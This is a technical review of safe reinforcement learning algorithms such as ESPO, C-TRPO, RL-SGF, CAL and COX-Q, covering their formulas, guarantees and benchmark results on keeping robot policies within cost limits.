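Projection helps little when the two directions are almost opposite. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) shows that projection multiplies each direction's length by the sine of the angle between them, which is 0.8 at 127 degrees but only 0.17 at 170. Sampling noise can easily dominate such a small update. When the sine falls below a chosen threshold, the paper's algorithm stops projecting and only lowers risk, so some of its updates still ignore reward.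 *KFCPO* (2025), another successor, also warns that projection alone cannot remove the conflict when the directions are nearly opposite. Its method adjusts the weights of the two gradients according to how close the policy is to the safety limit.

Belouadah and colleagues' CSPO algorithm keeps a Lagrangian penalty instead of using projection, but scales the correction by the length of the cost gradient, which reduces overshoot near the limit. A stronger correction restores safety faster but sacrifices more reward.

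Gu, Sel and colleagues found that PCRPO had higher reward and lower cost than CRPO on a walking task and the standing-up task. They also compared several soft zones on the walking task. Cost settled at the edge of a fixed zone that extended 20 on either side of the limit, but when the zone gradually shrank to nothing, cost settled at the limit and reward remained good. A wide zone early in training can therefore leave room for learning without permanently relaxing the limit.

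### ESPO's batch sizes

Efficient Safe Policy Optimization (ESPO), which Gu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, keeps PCRPO's three modes and adds a rule for how much data to collect:

X_{t+1} = X (1 + ζ⁺) if the policy is in the soft zone and the angle is above 90 degrees,
X_{t+1} = X (1 + ζ⁻) otherwise.

X is the standard batch size, ζ⁺ is zero or positive, and ζ⁻ is between −1 and 0. With X = 20,000, ζ⁺ = 0.1 and ζ⁻ = −0.4, the robot collects 22,000 steps after a conflict and 12,000 otherwise.

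The reasoning is that a good compromise between conflicting objectives is harder to find, so the algorithm needs better estimates. The projection formulas support this, because a projected reward direction contains part of the cost gradient, so errors in the estimates of both gradients affect it. When the gradients agree, almost any mix of them improves both objectives, so a rougher estimate may be enough.

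However, the rule also shrinks the batch when the policy is outside the soft zone, on the grounds that the update then has only one aim. The algorithm still needs an accurate cost estimate to choose the right mode. If episode costs vary as much as in the CPO example, halving the batch from 16 episodes to 8 raises the standard error from 7.5 to 10.6. A policy whose estimated cost is just below the zone may then receive a reward update when it is already unsafe. The algorithm also adjusts the batch size one batch late, because it detects a conflict only after collecting the data that reveal it.

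ESPO's published pseudocode applies projection when the gradients agree and plain averaging when they conflict. This is probably a mistake, so anyone reimplementing ESPO should follow the formulas in the main text.

### What the theorems assume

Gu and colleagues prove that ESPO converges at the same rate as CRPO, and their result also covers PCRPO. The proof assumes a tabular softmax policy, accurate policy evaluation and a tolerated excess h⁺ that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The result applies to a policy drawn at random from the training sequence, where policies whose updates emphasised reward are more likely to be drawn and those whose updates only lowered cost are never drawn. In practice ESPO returns the last policy, which the theorem does not cover.

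Like CPO's bound, this one is very loose at the scale of the experiments. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and the unstated constants set to 1, the bound allows an error of about 894 after 500 updates, although the largest possible total cost is again 100. Reducing the bound to 5 would take 16 million updates.

According to a second result, on oscillation, once the cost is at most b + h⁺, ESPO keeps it there and works at least partly on reward in every later update. The proof assumes exact cost estimates and a learning rate small enough that one reward update cannot cross the whole zone. For policies inside the zone, the proof then sets the weight on cost to 1 and the weight on reward to 0. When the gradients conflict, such an update leaves reward unchanged to first order, like the step (0, 0.8) in the example. The proof therefore shows that ESPO can stay in the zone, but not that it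 improves reward while there.

The claim is still plausible for the equal weights used in the experiments. With exact gradients, the projected mix lowers cost for any positive weights if the step is small enough. Hao and colleagues prove a similar result for their own algorithm, which weights each projected direction inversely to the length of the original gradient. They derive a maximum step size that works for any angle between the gradients short of 180 degrees and any ratio of their lengths. With smaller steps, every update under conflict raises reward and lowers risk.

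Their guarantee also requires exact gradients, and their measure of risk is a score for predicted future violations. The algorithm keeps lowering this score instead of stopping at a cost limit. This avoids switching at a boundary but may give up reward that a CMDP would allow. In a simulated emergency-braking task, however, the policy stayed safe in every state tested and came within 1.05% of the best possible result on average.

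ESPO's third result states that adjusting the batch size reduces the total data needed for a given accuracy. It assumes that the evaluation error falls linearly as the batch grows. Sampling error usually falls with the square root of the batch size, so a linear approximation is reasonable only for small changes, but the experiments cut some batches by half. The proof also relies on moving data from updates without gradient conflict to updates with conflict, but in two of the five tasks, the batches under conflict were no larger than the standard size.

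### How much data ESPO saved

The experiments used two sets of simulated tasks. The first three tasks below come from Safety-MuJoCo, a collection that Gu, Sel and colleagues built for PCRPO. In these, a robot arm reaches for a target, a two-legged robot walks, and a humanoid stands up. The other two are walking tasks with speed limits from OmniSafe. Batch sizes are in steps, and the size used when the gradients conflict is listed first.

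| Task | Cost limit | Soft zone | Batch sizes | ESPO's total steps | Other methods' total steps | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 40 | up to 40 | 17,600 / 11,200 | 5.7 million | 8 million | 29% |
| Walker | 40 | 40 and above | 16,000 / 8,000 | 6.2 million | 8 million | 22.5% |
| HumanoidStandup | 1,400 | 1,400 to 1,700 | 16,000 / 8,000 | 5.1 million | 8 million | 36% |
| Hopper | 25 | 16 to 34 | 22,000 / 12,000 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 27% |
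| Ant | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 22,000 / 12,000 | 7.6 million | 10 million | 24% |

In the abstract, Gu and colleagues report using 25–29% fewer samples. These figures seem to be the averages for the two sets of tasks, because the individual reductions range from 22.5% to 36%. The researchers also report 21–38% less training time.

The totals count the steps each method used over 500 updates, not the steps it needed to reach the same performance. ESPO used fewer steps because most of its batches were smaller. The other methods used 16,000 steps per update on the Safety-MuJoCo tasks and 20,000 on the OmniSafe tasks, for totals of exactly 8 million and 10 million. CRPO or PCRPO might have reached its final reward long before the 8 millionth step, or might have needed many more steps to match ESPO, so the saving at equal performance could be larger or smaller than the difference in the table.

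The smaller batches did not lower the final reward. Gu and colleagues report that ESPO earned more reward than CRPO and PCRPO on Reacher and Walker, and that on HumanoidStandup it beat CRPO and roughly matched PCRPO. They also report that ESPO kept to the cost limits, which CRPO and PCRPO struggled to do during training on Reacher and Walker. The comparison with PCRPO is more informative because ESPO uses the same kinds of update as PCRPO but a different batch rule.

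But reducing every batch would save data with any method. On Reacher, ESPO took 5.7 million steps, and 500 batches of the smaller size would take 5.6 million. Fewer than 25 of its batches could have been the larger size, so this run was almost the same as training with a fixed batch of 11,200 steps. The published comparisons do not show that gradient conflict is a useful signal, because none of them tests ESPO against PCRPO at a fixed batch size and the same total number of steps.

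The appendix reports further tests, all on Walker. Raising the batch size under conflict from 16,000 to 19,200 steps increased reward but lengthened training from 58 to 67 minutes. This supports using more data under conflict, although extra data might have helped just as much when the gradients did not conflict. Lowering the cost limit from 40 to 30 left reward about the same and lengthened training to 63 minutes, which Gu and colleagues attribute to greater conflict.

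With reward weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, training took 54, 58 and 67 minutes, and ESPO performed well each time. A higher weight probably keeps the policy longer in the soft zone, where conflict triggers full-size batches. ESPO also worked well with learning rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

The costs in these tasks are easier to learn from than collisions. On Walker and Reacher, the cost is based on the robot's squared actions and represents energy use. On HumanoidStandup, it combines the actions with the forces on the body. These costs provide information at every step, while a robot that rarely enters a hazard produces few examples for estimating a gradient. Smaller batches may work less well when unsafe events are rare.

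### What the update counts show

Gu and colleagues counted the updates of each kind on HumanoidStandup:

| Algorithm | Reward only | Reward and cost | Cost only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPO | 298 | 199 | 3 |
| CRPO | 178 | 0 | 322 |

According to the published percentages, ESPO spent 99.4% of its updates at least partly on reward inside the safe region, compared with 35.6% for CRPO. But that safe region includes the soft zone, which on this task lies between the cost limit of 1,400 and 1,700, so the 199 mixed updates followed batches whose measured cost was at or above the limit. When the three cost-only updates are included, about 40% of ESPO's batches were at or above the limit, compared with about 64% of CRPO's. ESPO still did better, but by much less than the published percentages suggest.

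The share of updates that work on reward also depends on the settings. On Walker, the soft zone has no upper limit, so ESPO can never make a cost-only update, and 100% of its updates would work on reward however unsafe the policy became.

A cost-only update can still be useful, because it can bring an unsafe policy back within the limit. In the two-parameter example, CRPO's cost updates make room for later gains in reward, but CRPO gains only 0.4 per update, half of the 0.8 available along the boundary. Counting updates doesn't measure this loss, because it treats a mixed update as equal to a full reward update. If each mixed update counts as half a reward update, ESPO's share falls from 99.4% to about 80%, still more than twice CRPO's.

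Gu and colleagues say they developed ESPO to address reversion to earlier policies and premature convergence, but they measure neither directly. ESPO never restores an earlier policy, so the cost-only updates are the closest measure of undone progress. Less premature convergence could explain the higher final reward, but so could better gradient estimates or a more permissive soft zone. Gu and colleagues could test for premature convergence by checking whether the weaker methods had stopped trying new behaviour, or whether extra exploration would have let them catch up.

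In the Safety-MuJoCo experiments, the algorithm also ignores the cost limit for the first 40 of the 500 updates so that the robot can explore freely, which is unrelated to gradient conflict. These updates take 640,000 steps at the standard batch size. This may help the robot avoid settling early on a cautious but poor policy, but a physical robot would have to run those steps without the limit's protection.

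## How C-TRPO and RL-SGF keep intermediate policies within the limit

CPO and CRPO let the policy reach the cost limit and correct it after a batch shows a violation. Two newer algorithms try to prevent violations. Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), which Milosevic and colleagues presented in 2025, allows smaller increases in cost as the policy approaches the limit. Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Gradient Flow (RL-SGF), the algorithm in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leaves room in each update for errors in the predicted cost. Both should need fewer recovery steps, but they may need more updates, or more data per update, to reach the same reward.

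### A distance that includes cost

CPO's trust region takes no account of cost, so CPO needs a separate cost condition. C-TRPO builds the condition into the distance between policies:

distance = KL(π ‖ π_k) + β B.

B is a barrier term and β sets its weight. Several barrier functions would work. The logarithmic one is

B = −log(1 − w) − w, where w = (V_c(π) − V_c(π_k)) / (b − V_c(π_k)).

The denominator of w is the margin between the current policy's cost and the limit, so w is the share of that margin that the new policy would use up. If cost stays the same, w and B are both zero. As the new policy's cost approaches the limit, w approaches 1 and B grows without bound. The trust region contains only policies within a finite distance δ, so no policy at or above the limit can be in it.

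With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, one update can use at most 13.5% of the margin. A robot with a cost of 20 and a limit of 25 can therefore move to a cost of about 20.7, while CPO could let it reach 25 in one update. If every update used the full 13.5%, the robot would need sixteen updates, or 320,000 steps in batches of 20,000, to shrink its margin from 5 to 0.5.

A smaller β weakens the barrier. At β = 0.01, an update can use 84% of the margin, and at β = 0.001, more than 99.9%. As β approaches zero, the trust region grows to fill the set of policies CPO considers, and C-TRPO's update becomes the same as CPO's.

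The barrier also changes the direction of the update. Near the limit, it narrows the trust region along the cost gradient, so steps that change cost must be short, while steps that don't change cost can be as long as before. In the two-parameter example from the discussion of CRPO, C-TRPO's step turns towards (0.8, 0.6) as the margin shrinks. This step follows the boundary and gains twice as much reward per update as CRPO's switching.

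### Why sampled updates can still be unsafe

C-TRPO's exact update is safe if the first policy is safe and the true cost of every candidate policy is known. In practice, a candidate's cost can't be measured before running it, so C-TRPO predicts it from cost advantages, as CPO does, and estimates the margin from the current batch. An error in either the prediction or the margin can make an unsafe policy look safe.

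Milosevic and colleagues derive a worst-case bound of the same form as CPO's. It is tighter when the barrier term takes up part of an update's permitted distance. If an update is predicted to leave cost unchanged, the barrier term is zero and the bound is as loose as CPO's.

They also prove a stronger result for a continuous-time version, in which the steps are infinitely small and the gradients exact. The error in the predicted cost shrinks with the square of the step length, so it vanishes in this version. A policy that starts safe then stays safe, and its reward converges to the best that any safe policy can achieve. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and a policy that can represent every possible behaviour, such as a tabular softmax policy. Neither guarantee applies to a neural network trained on finite batches.

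The experiments used a barrier built from x log x instead of −log x. In the exact update this barrier is also infinite at the limit, but in the sampled version it rises only to a finite value, equal to the margin, and jumps to infinity beyond the limit. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the trust region can therefore touch the predicted limit once the margin is 0.01 or less. This hardly matters in practice, because the error in measuring cost is usually far larger than 0.01.

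### Recovering to 80% of the limit

The barrier has no meaning for a policy that is already unsafe, because its margin is negative. C-TRPO then takes recovery steps like CPO's.

If recovery stopped as soon as cost fell to 25, the policy could get stuck near that limit without learning much about the task. At a cost of 24.9 the margin is only 0.1, and the logarithmic barrier would allow a rise of about 0.01 per update. The cost estimated from the next batch might well be 26 by chance, which would trigger another recovery step.

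C-TRPO avoids this with hysteresis, meaning that the threshold for ending recovery is lower than the one for starting it. Recovery starts when cost exceeds the limit of 25 and continues until cost falls to 20 (80% of the limit) or below. This margin of at least 5 gives the policy room for useful changes and some protection against a noisy measurement.

The extra margin requires more data. Suppose an update produces a policy with a cost of 43 and each recovery step lowers the cost by 10. Without hysteresis, recovery ends after two steps, at a cost of 23. With hysteresis, it takes a third step, which lowers the cost to 13 but uses another batch of 20,000 environment steps without trying to improve reward. Hysteresis saves data overall only if the larger margin prevents enough later violations.

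In an ablation, Milosevic and colleagues removed one component at a time to separate the effects of hysteresis and the barrier. Hysteresis made both CPO and C-TRPO safer but slightly reduced C-TRPO's reward. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had a lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the barrier also improved safety.

### Results on eight tasks

In the main experiment, the benchmark mentioned in the discussion of CPO, ten algorithms each trained for 10 million steps per task. The first four tasks below limit the robot's speed, and the others test navigation. Each cell gives the final reward, final cost and cost regret, in that order. P3O is a version of PPO with a fixed penalty on predicted cost above the limit.

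| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,099 / 18.8 / 244 | 3,107 / 25.1 / 1,324 | 3,123 / 21.2 / 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,834 / 20.0 / 105 | 2,824 / 23.1 / 1,142 | 3,020 / 27.0 / 228 |
| Humanoid | 5,513 / 12.2 / 186 | 5,570 / 16.2 / 117 | 5,492 / 4.2 / 0 |
| Hopper | 1,669 / 20.4 / 1,056 | 1,696 / 25.7 / 3,568 | 1,634 / 14.6 / 14 |
| CarButton | 1.0 / 36.8 / 6,300 | 1.1 / 33.5 / 6,067 | 0.2 / 40.9 / 12,134 |
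| PointGoal | 20.9 / 29.6 / 2,460 | 20.4 / 28.2 / 2,532 | 5.7 / 17.1 / 1,215 |
| RacecarCircle | 30.3 / 21.7 / 1,466 | 29.8 / 23.1 / 2,247 | 0.9 / 13.1 / 1,368 |
| PointPush | 0.9 / 27.1 / 2,626 | 0.7 / 28.9 / 2,701 | 0.7 / 14.1 / 832 |

Averaged over the tasks, C-TRPO earned about as much reward as the leading methods and ended within the limit. Its average cost regret was much lower than that of the other high-reward methods. The PPO and TRPO versions of the Lagrangian method both had higher cost regret than C-TRPO in every task.

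The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. C-TRPO's cost regret was 70% to 91% lower than CPO's in Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, but the uncertainty ranges overlap in the other five tasks. C-TRPO's final cost was also above the limit of 25 in three of the four navigation tasks. If each batch had 20,000 steps, a cost regret of 2,460 in PointGoal would mean the policies exceeded the limit by about 5 on average throughout training.

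The speed tasks probably suit C-TRPO because the robot's speed depends directly on its actions, which makes cost easy to predict. Cost is harder to predict when a small robot must avoid hazards in a random layout. Milosevic and colleagues report that C-TRPO depends heavily on accurate cost estimates, and cost regret rose when they added noise to these estimates in the Ant task.

Belouadah and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested C-TRPO. Its final cost met the limit in all five of their speed tasks and, narrowly, in PointGoal, but exceeded it in CarGoal (28.3), PointButton (28.9) and CarButton (34.8). C-TRPO also earned less reward than CPO in all four goal and button tasks.

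P3O had the lowest cost regret on average, but in two tasks it earned far less reward than C-TRPO, with 5.7 versus 20.9 in PointGoal and 0.9 versus 30.3 in RacecarCircle. Its final costs in those tasks were 17.1 and 13.1, so it left much of the allowed cost unused. In the speed tasks, its reward nearly matched or exceeded C-TRPO's. In CarButton, its cost regret was almost twice that of C-TRPO. Later tests of P3O in the CRAX suite conflict with these findings.

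### A version without separate recovery steps

C-TRPO also inherits TRPO's inefficient use of data. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) proposes C3PO, a successor based on PPO. C3PO replaces the barrier with a penalty on updates predicted to raise the cost by more than 5% of the margin. If the policy already exceeds the limit, the penalty applies unless the update is predicted to bring the cost back within it. Every update still includes reward, so no batch is used only for recovery.

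The paper also links early violations to premature convergence. A policy that reaches the limit early in training may settle on a poor solution there, because every nearby improvement would break the limit, while one that approaches gradually from well inside the safe set has more freedom to find a better solution first. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence consists of overall scores and a few training curves that the appendix describes as hand-picked.

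C3PO earned more reward than C-TRPO in PointGoal (23.8 compared with 19.3 in this set of runs), but its final cost was 37.9. In CarButton its cost was 53.4, more than twice the limit. It stayed well within the limit in the four speed tasks. Removing the reward-free recovery steps therefore did not solve the problem in the navigation tasks, and in two of them it may have made the final policy less safe.

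### RL-SGF leaves room for curvature

RL-SGF adds an allowance for the upward curve in cost that CPO's straight-line prediction misses. In the notation used for CPO, where x is the parameter change and c the excess over the limit, the update solves

maximise g_r · x − ‖x‖² / (2h)
subject to αhc + g_c · x + ‖x‖² / (2h) ≤ 0.

The number h sets the step size, and α controls how quickly the policy may use up its margin. The last term in the condition is the allowance.

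Suppose the cost gradient changes by at most L for each unit of movement in the parameters. The excess after the update is then at most c + g_c · x + (L/2)‖x‖². If h is smaller than 1/L, the allowance is at least as large as the possible error, (L/2)‖x‖², so the condition guarantees that the new excess is at most (1 − αh)c. For a safe policy, c is negative, so the new policy is also safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − αh of the old margin. In the main experiment, α = 1 and h = 0.5, so this fraction is one half.

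In effect, RL-SGF starts with the ordinary reward step, h · g_r, and moves it to the nearest step that satisfies the condition. In the two-parameter example, with the policy exactly at the limit and h = 0.5, the ordinary step is (0.5, 0), which would raise cost. RL-SGF instead takes a step of about (0.15, 0.18). This step gains 0.15 units of reward and is predicted to lower cost by 0.05 units, just enough to cover the allowance.

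The solution can also be written as

x = h / (1 + u) · (g_r − u g_c).

This resembles a Lagrangian update with penalty weight u. Like CPO, RL-SGF recalculates the weight from each batch. A larger u also shortens the reward part of the step.

### More episodes, fewer unsafe policies

The algorithm estimates c and both gradients from N episodes. Mestres and colleagues calculate how large N must be for the next policy to be safe with a chosen probability. This N is proportional to 1/M², where M is the largest estimation error at which the update is still safe. For small steps, M is close to (1 − αh) times the margin. Halving the margin therefore requires about four times as many episodes, and a policy very close to the limit would need a very large batch even for a small update.

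The guarantee covers one update at a time. To keep the total chance of an unsafe policy below 5% over 1,500 updates, each update may fail with a probability of at most one in 30,000. For a policy with 800 parameters, this takes only about 1.7 times as many episodes as allowing a 5% chance of failure at every update, because N depends on the logarithm of the failure probability.

A learner can't calculate N in advance because M depends on the estimates. It has to collect a batch, check whether the batch is large enough, and add episodes if it isn't. Repeated checks give a misleading batch more chances to pass, so a careful implementation would need a stricter test.

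In the main experiment, a small navigation problem, a point moved across a 10-by-10-unit square towards a target while avoiding five obstacles. Training began with a safe policy that pushed the point away from the obstacles and continued for 1,500 updates of 100 episodes each. Over five runs, 99.96% of RL-SGF's policies and 99.88% of CPO's had an estimated cost within the limit, which leaves about 3 and 9 unsafe policies out of 7,500, respectively. Only 27% or 85% of a Lagrangian method's policies were safe, depending on its initial penalty weight. RL-SGF also earned slightly more reward than CPO.

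In a second test, a simulated wheeled robot started with a random policy that was usually unsafe. RL-SGF and CPO both recovered much faster than the Lagrangian method, and RL-SGF ended with clearly more reward than CPO. CPO was almost always safe in these experiments, so RL-SGF's advantage over it was mainly in reward.

Mestres and colleagues then varied N on their navigation problem. With 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of the policies were unsafe. The number fell further with larger batches, reaching zero at 400 episodes. Over 1,500 updates, the robot would need 600,000 episodes instead of 15,000, or forty times as much data, to avoid fewer than six unsafe policies. This might be justified on a physical robot, where an unsafe policy can cause a real crash, but not in a simulator.

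Safety probably increases the number of episodes needed by less than a factor of forty, because larger batches also produced more progress per update. Measuring the increase would require comparing how many episodes training takes at each batch size to reach the same reward.

Even the largest batches were far smaller than the theory requires. In the main experiment, each step in a collision counts as 0.99 and each safe step as a number between −0.01 and 0, so the margin cannot exceed about 0.32. For a small update and a 95% probability of safety, the formula requires at least 300,000 episodes, but the experiment used 100. The guarantee therefore does not explain the safety observed in the experiment. Mestres and colleagues suggest that their bound may be too conservative for this environment.

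"Safe" is also a weak standard here, because meeting this limit guarantees only that a policy's chance of collision is below about one half per episode. The looser settings for the wheeled robot guarantee nothing about collisions. The policies may have collided much less often, but the percentages above count policies that met the limit, not episodes without a collision.

### How log-barrier methods bias the final policy

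An older approach puts the barrier into the objective instead of the distance. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, study a method that, for a single limit, maximises

V_r(π) + η log(b − V_c(π)).

The logarithm falls without bound as cost approaches the limit, which pushes the policy back into the safe set. Like the exact version of C-TRPO, the method must start from a safe policy.

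The barrier remains in the objective at the end of training, so the policy that maximizes this objective differs from the best safe policy. Suppose each extra hazard step earns the robot 0.5 more reward. Each extra step also increases the barrier penalty by about η divided by the margin, which is the number of hazard steps left before the limit. Training settles where the added penalty equals the added reward, at a margin of η/0.5. With η = 2 and a limit of 25, the robot takes 21 hazard steps and gives up 2 units of reward.

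C-TRPO avoids this bias because its barrier measures change from the current policy. The barrier resets to zero after each update, so the policy can keep moving towards the limit as long as reward improves. RL-SGF also avoids the bias because, with exact estimates, it stops only where no small change to the policy could raise reward without exceeding the limit, or where cost cannot fall any further. It ends near such a point when the estimates are sampled, and more episodes bring it closer.

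A smaller η reduces the bias of a log-barrier method but makes learning harder, because the policy ends closer to the limit, where the gradient is very sensitive to the estimated margin. If the true margin is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.25, the barrier term in the gradient is twice as large as it should be. The algorithm therefore needs more data and shorter steps.

Ni and Kamgarpour's method keeps every policy during training safe with high probability. To come within ε of the best reward that the policy class allows, it needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. A comparable algorithm that keeps only the average violation at zero needs 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples by 64 for their method and by 16 for the comparable algorithm. These figures are upper bounds for two particular algorithms, so a better method might achieve the same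 safety with fewer samples.

Log-barrier methods can also exceed the limit in practice. Belouadah and colleagues tested IPO, which adds a log barrier to PPO, and its final cost exceeded the limit of 25 in eight of nine tasks. In Hopper, IPO had a cost of 27.1 and a reward of 186, while C-TRPO earned 1,597 within the limit. IPO's need for a safe starting policy may explain part of this, because a randomly initialised robot often begins outside the region where the barrier works.

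## How COX-Q reuses old data and limits the cost of exploring

C-TRPO and RL-SGF make unsafe policies rarer, but they discard each batch of data after one update. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) proposes COX-Q, an off-policy alternative that reuses old experience, including experience from unsafe policies, and tries to limit the cost of exploring.

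### What an unsafe policy leaves in the buffer

Each record in the replay buffer contains a state s, an action a, the reward, the cost c and the next state s′. A cost critic Q_c(s, a) predicts the discounted future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. To train the critic, the algorithm draws old records and moves Q_c(s, a) towards

c + γ Q_c(s′, a′),

where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in s′. Only a′ depends on the policy, and the algorithm can choose it afresh each time, so it needs no importance weights.

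In the earlier example, CPO discarded the 40,000 steps that the robot spent above the cost limit. COX-Q's buffer for navigation tasks holds a million steps, so it would keep each of those steps until a million more had been collected. They are valuable because a safe policy produces few examples of danger. Replay lets COX-Q keep learning from them, but it doesn't prevent the violations that occurred while they were being collected.

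In early trials with a simulated car, Li and colleagues let the episode continue after the car left the road. The car often stayed off the road until time ran out, which filled the buffer with useless unsafe records and severely slowed learning. They now end the episode as soon as the car leaves the road.

Researchers adopted off-policy data for constrained problems gradually. Liang, Que and Modiano (2018), in *Accelerated Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used it only to help set the Lagrangian penalty weight and still updated the policy on-policy. Even this limited use improved sample efficiency on a simulated walking task. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that updating the policy off-policy as well was hard because Lagrangian methods need an accurate estimate of the current policy's cost, and because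 updating the policy through several critics at once can make training unstable.

### Why learned costs are too low

An on-policy learner can measure its policy's cost by averaging over the latest batch, but an off-policy learner usually relies on the cost critic. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that errors in this critic do more harm than errors in the reward critic. Reward estimates are useful as long as they rank the actions correctly, but the algorithm has to compare cost estimates with a fixed limit. If the true cost is just below the limit and the estimate is just above it, the penalty weight moves in the wrong direction.

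The errors also tend to make costs look too low, because a policy that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. This happens even when the errors for each action average zero. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 20, and each estimate is independently wrong by +5 or −5 with equal probability. The lower estimate will be 15 three times out of four and 25 otherwise, for an average of 17.5. With four such actions, the average falls to about 15.6.

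The policy makes this kind of choice whenever the penalty weight is above zero. The errors from these choices build up because the critic learns from its own predictions. If each choice adds an error of −0.05 and γ is 0.99, the accumulated error approaches −5.

If the robot underestimates an action's cost, it takes the action because it looks safe, and can correct the estimate only after it commits a violation and records the true cost. It may never correct an overestimate, because it avoids the action and collects no evidence about it.

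Small errors matter because the critic works with discounted costs. To compare its estimates with a limit of b per episode of T steps, COX-Q and similar methods convert the limit to

d = b (1 − γ^T) / (T (1 − γ)).

In COX-Q's navigation tasks, b is 10, T is 400 and γ is 0.975, so d is about 1. An average critic error of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to one hazard step per episode.

Wu and colleagues tested SAC with a Lagrangian penalty on two tasks and compared the critic's estimates with the average cost of 100 new episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy often exceeded the limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent underestimation in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, so the problem also occurs in on-policy learning.

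### Correcting the estimates with CAL and MICE

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost critics and uses

mean estimate + k × standard deviation of the estimates.

If four critics predict costs of 18, 20, 22 and 24 and k is 0.5, CAL uses 22.1 instead of the mean of 21. The critics' predictions differ most where they have little data, so the safety margin is largest there and shrinks as they learn. CAL also increases the penalty weight immediately when the estimated cost exceeds the limit, which reduces the lag of the ordinary Lagrangian method.

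Wu and colleagues found far more violations with k set to 0, and on two of the navigation tasks the policy never settled within the limit. Setting k too high reduced reward. With a suitable k, CAL could reuse its data heavily, making 20 updates per environment step on most tasks. Raising the number of updates in other off-policy methods improved their reward but not their safety.

On five Safety Gym tasks, CAL trained for 100,000 to 300,000 steps, while the on-policy methods trained for 5 million. CAL's reward was broadly comparable with theirs, although IPO's was higher on several tasks. The on-policy methods ran until their results settled, which took more steps than they needed to match CAL, so CAL's advantage in sample efficiency is smaller than the ratio of the step counts.

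Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where the bidding policy could change only once a week. An unsuccessful update wastes a week of data, or 51.2 million records. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next-best method and missed advertisers' target returns 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% for that method.

Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), by Gao and colleagues, stores unsafe states that the previous policy visited and raises cost estimates only for similar states, by adding an extra cost. The size of the extra cost depends on whether the critic's recent estimates were too high or too low. MICE extends on-policy methods such as CPO, letting them keep some of their unsafe experience.

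In four speed-limited tasks, MICE's average cost stayed within the limit throughout 10 million steps. Adding the same constant to every estimate instead reduced reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. MICE's worst-case bound is CPO's bound minus the expected extra cost, so it is tighter but can still be too loose to be useful.

### When caution prevents learning

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues address premature convergence caused by too much caution. They trained agents in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually costs 2, but it costs 20 when a guard is present. The long route always costs 4. The agents had to keep the average cost of their worst 5% of episodes at or below 5, so the long route was the right choice.

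An existing off-policy method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), often learned to take neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long route and then exploring it too little to correct the estimate.

The Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC) algorithm explores with a separate policy, which shifts each action towards higher reward and lower cost, using the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible cost. An unfamiliar route therefore looks promising until the agent has tried it. With a 15% chance of a guard, all ten ORAC runs learned the long route, compared with six of ten for WCSAC. With a 10% chance, eight ORAC runs and three WCSAC runs learned it.

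When the chance of a guard was 15%, ORAC also took fewer steps on average than WCSAC, 230,000 compared with 308,000, but these averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's six successful runs must have averaged about 180,000 steps, so in this setting ORAC was more reliable but not faster when both succeeded. The maze also contained a small bonus to draw agents towards the long route.

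McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. It aims for a safe final policy, but its exploratory actions can exceed the cost limit during training.

### How COX-Q chooses an exploratory action

Like ORAC, COX-Q chooses the direction of exploration based on the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible cost, but it also limits the predicted cost of each exploratory action. It has five reward critics and five cost critics. The average of each group's estimates is the best guess, and the spread between them measures uncertainty.

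The direction also depends on whether the predicted cost is within the limit d. If it is, COX-Q follows g_r, the direction in which optimistic reward rises fastest. The paper's pseudocode also subtracts a cost term here, but its text does not. If the predicted cost is above d, COX-Q starts with g_r − λg_c, where g_c is the direction in which optimistic cost rises fastest. It then removes any part that would lower reward or raise cost.

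Suppose the robot's action has two components with equal variance in the policy, g_r is (1, 0), g_c is (0.6, −0.8) and λ is 0.5. The combined direction is (0.7, 0.4), which still raises cost by 0.1 per unit. Removing the component along g_c gives (0.64, 0.48), which raises reward and leaves cost unchanged. PCRPO uses a similar projection when it updates the policy's parameters, but COX-Q applies it to individual actions while collecting data.

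COX-Q then decides how far to move. Let g* be the chosen direction, Σ the variances of the policy's actions and η the largest step that the trust region allows. The algorithm shifts the average action by η*Σg*, where

η* = η if s < 0,
η* = min(η, r/s) if s > 0 and r ≥ 0,
η* = 0 otherwise.

Here r is the remaining cost budget, which is d minus the average cost estimate, and s is the predicted rise in cost per unit of step length, also based on the average estimate.

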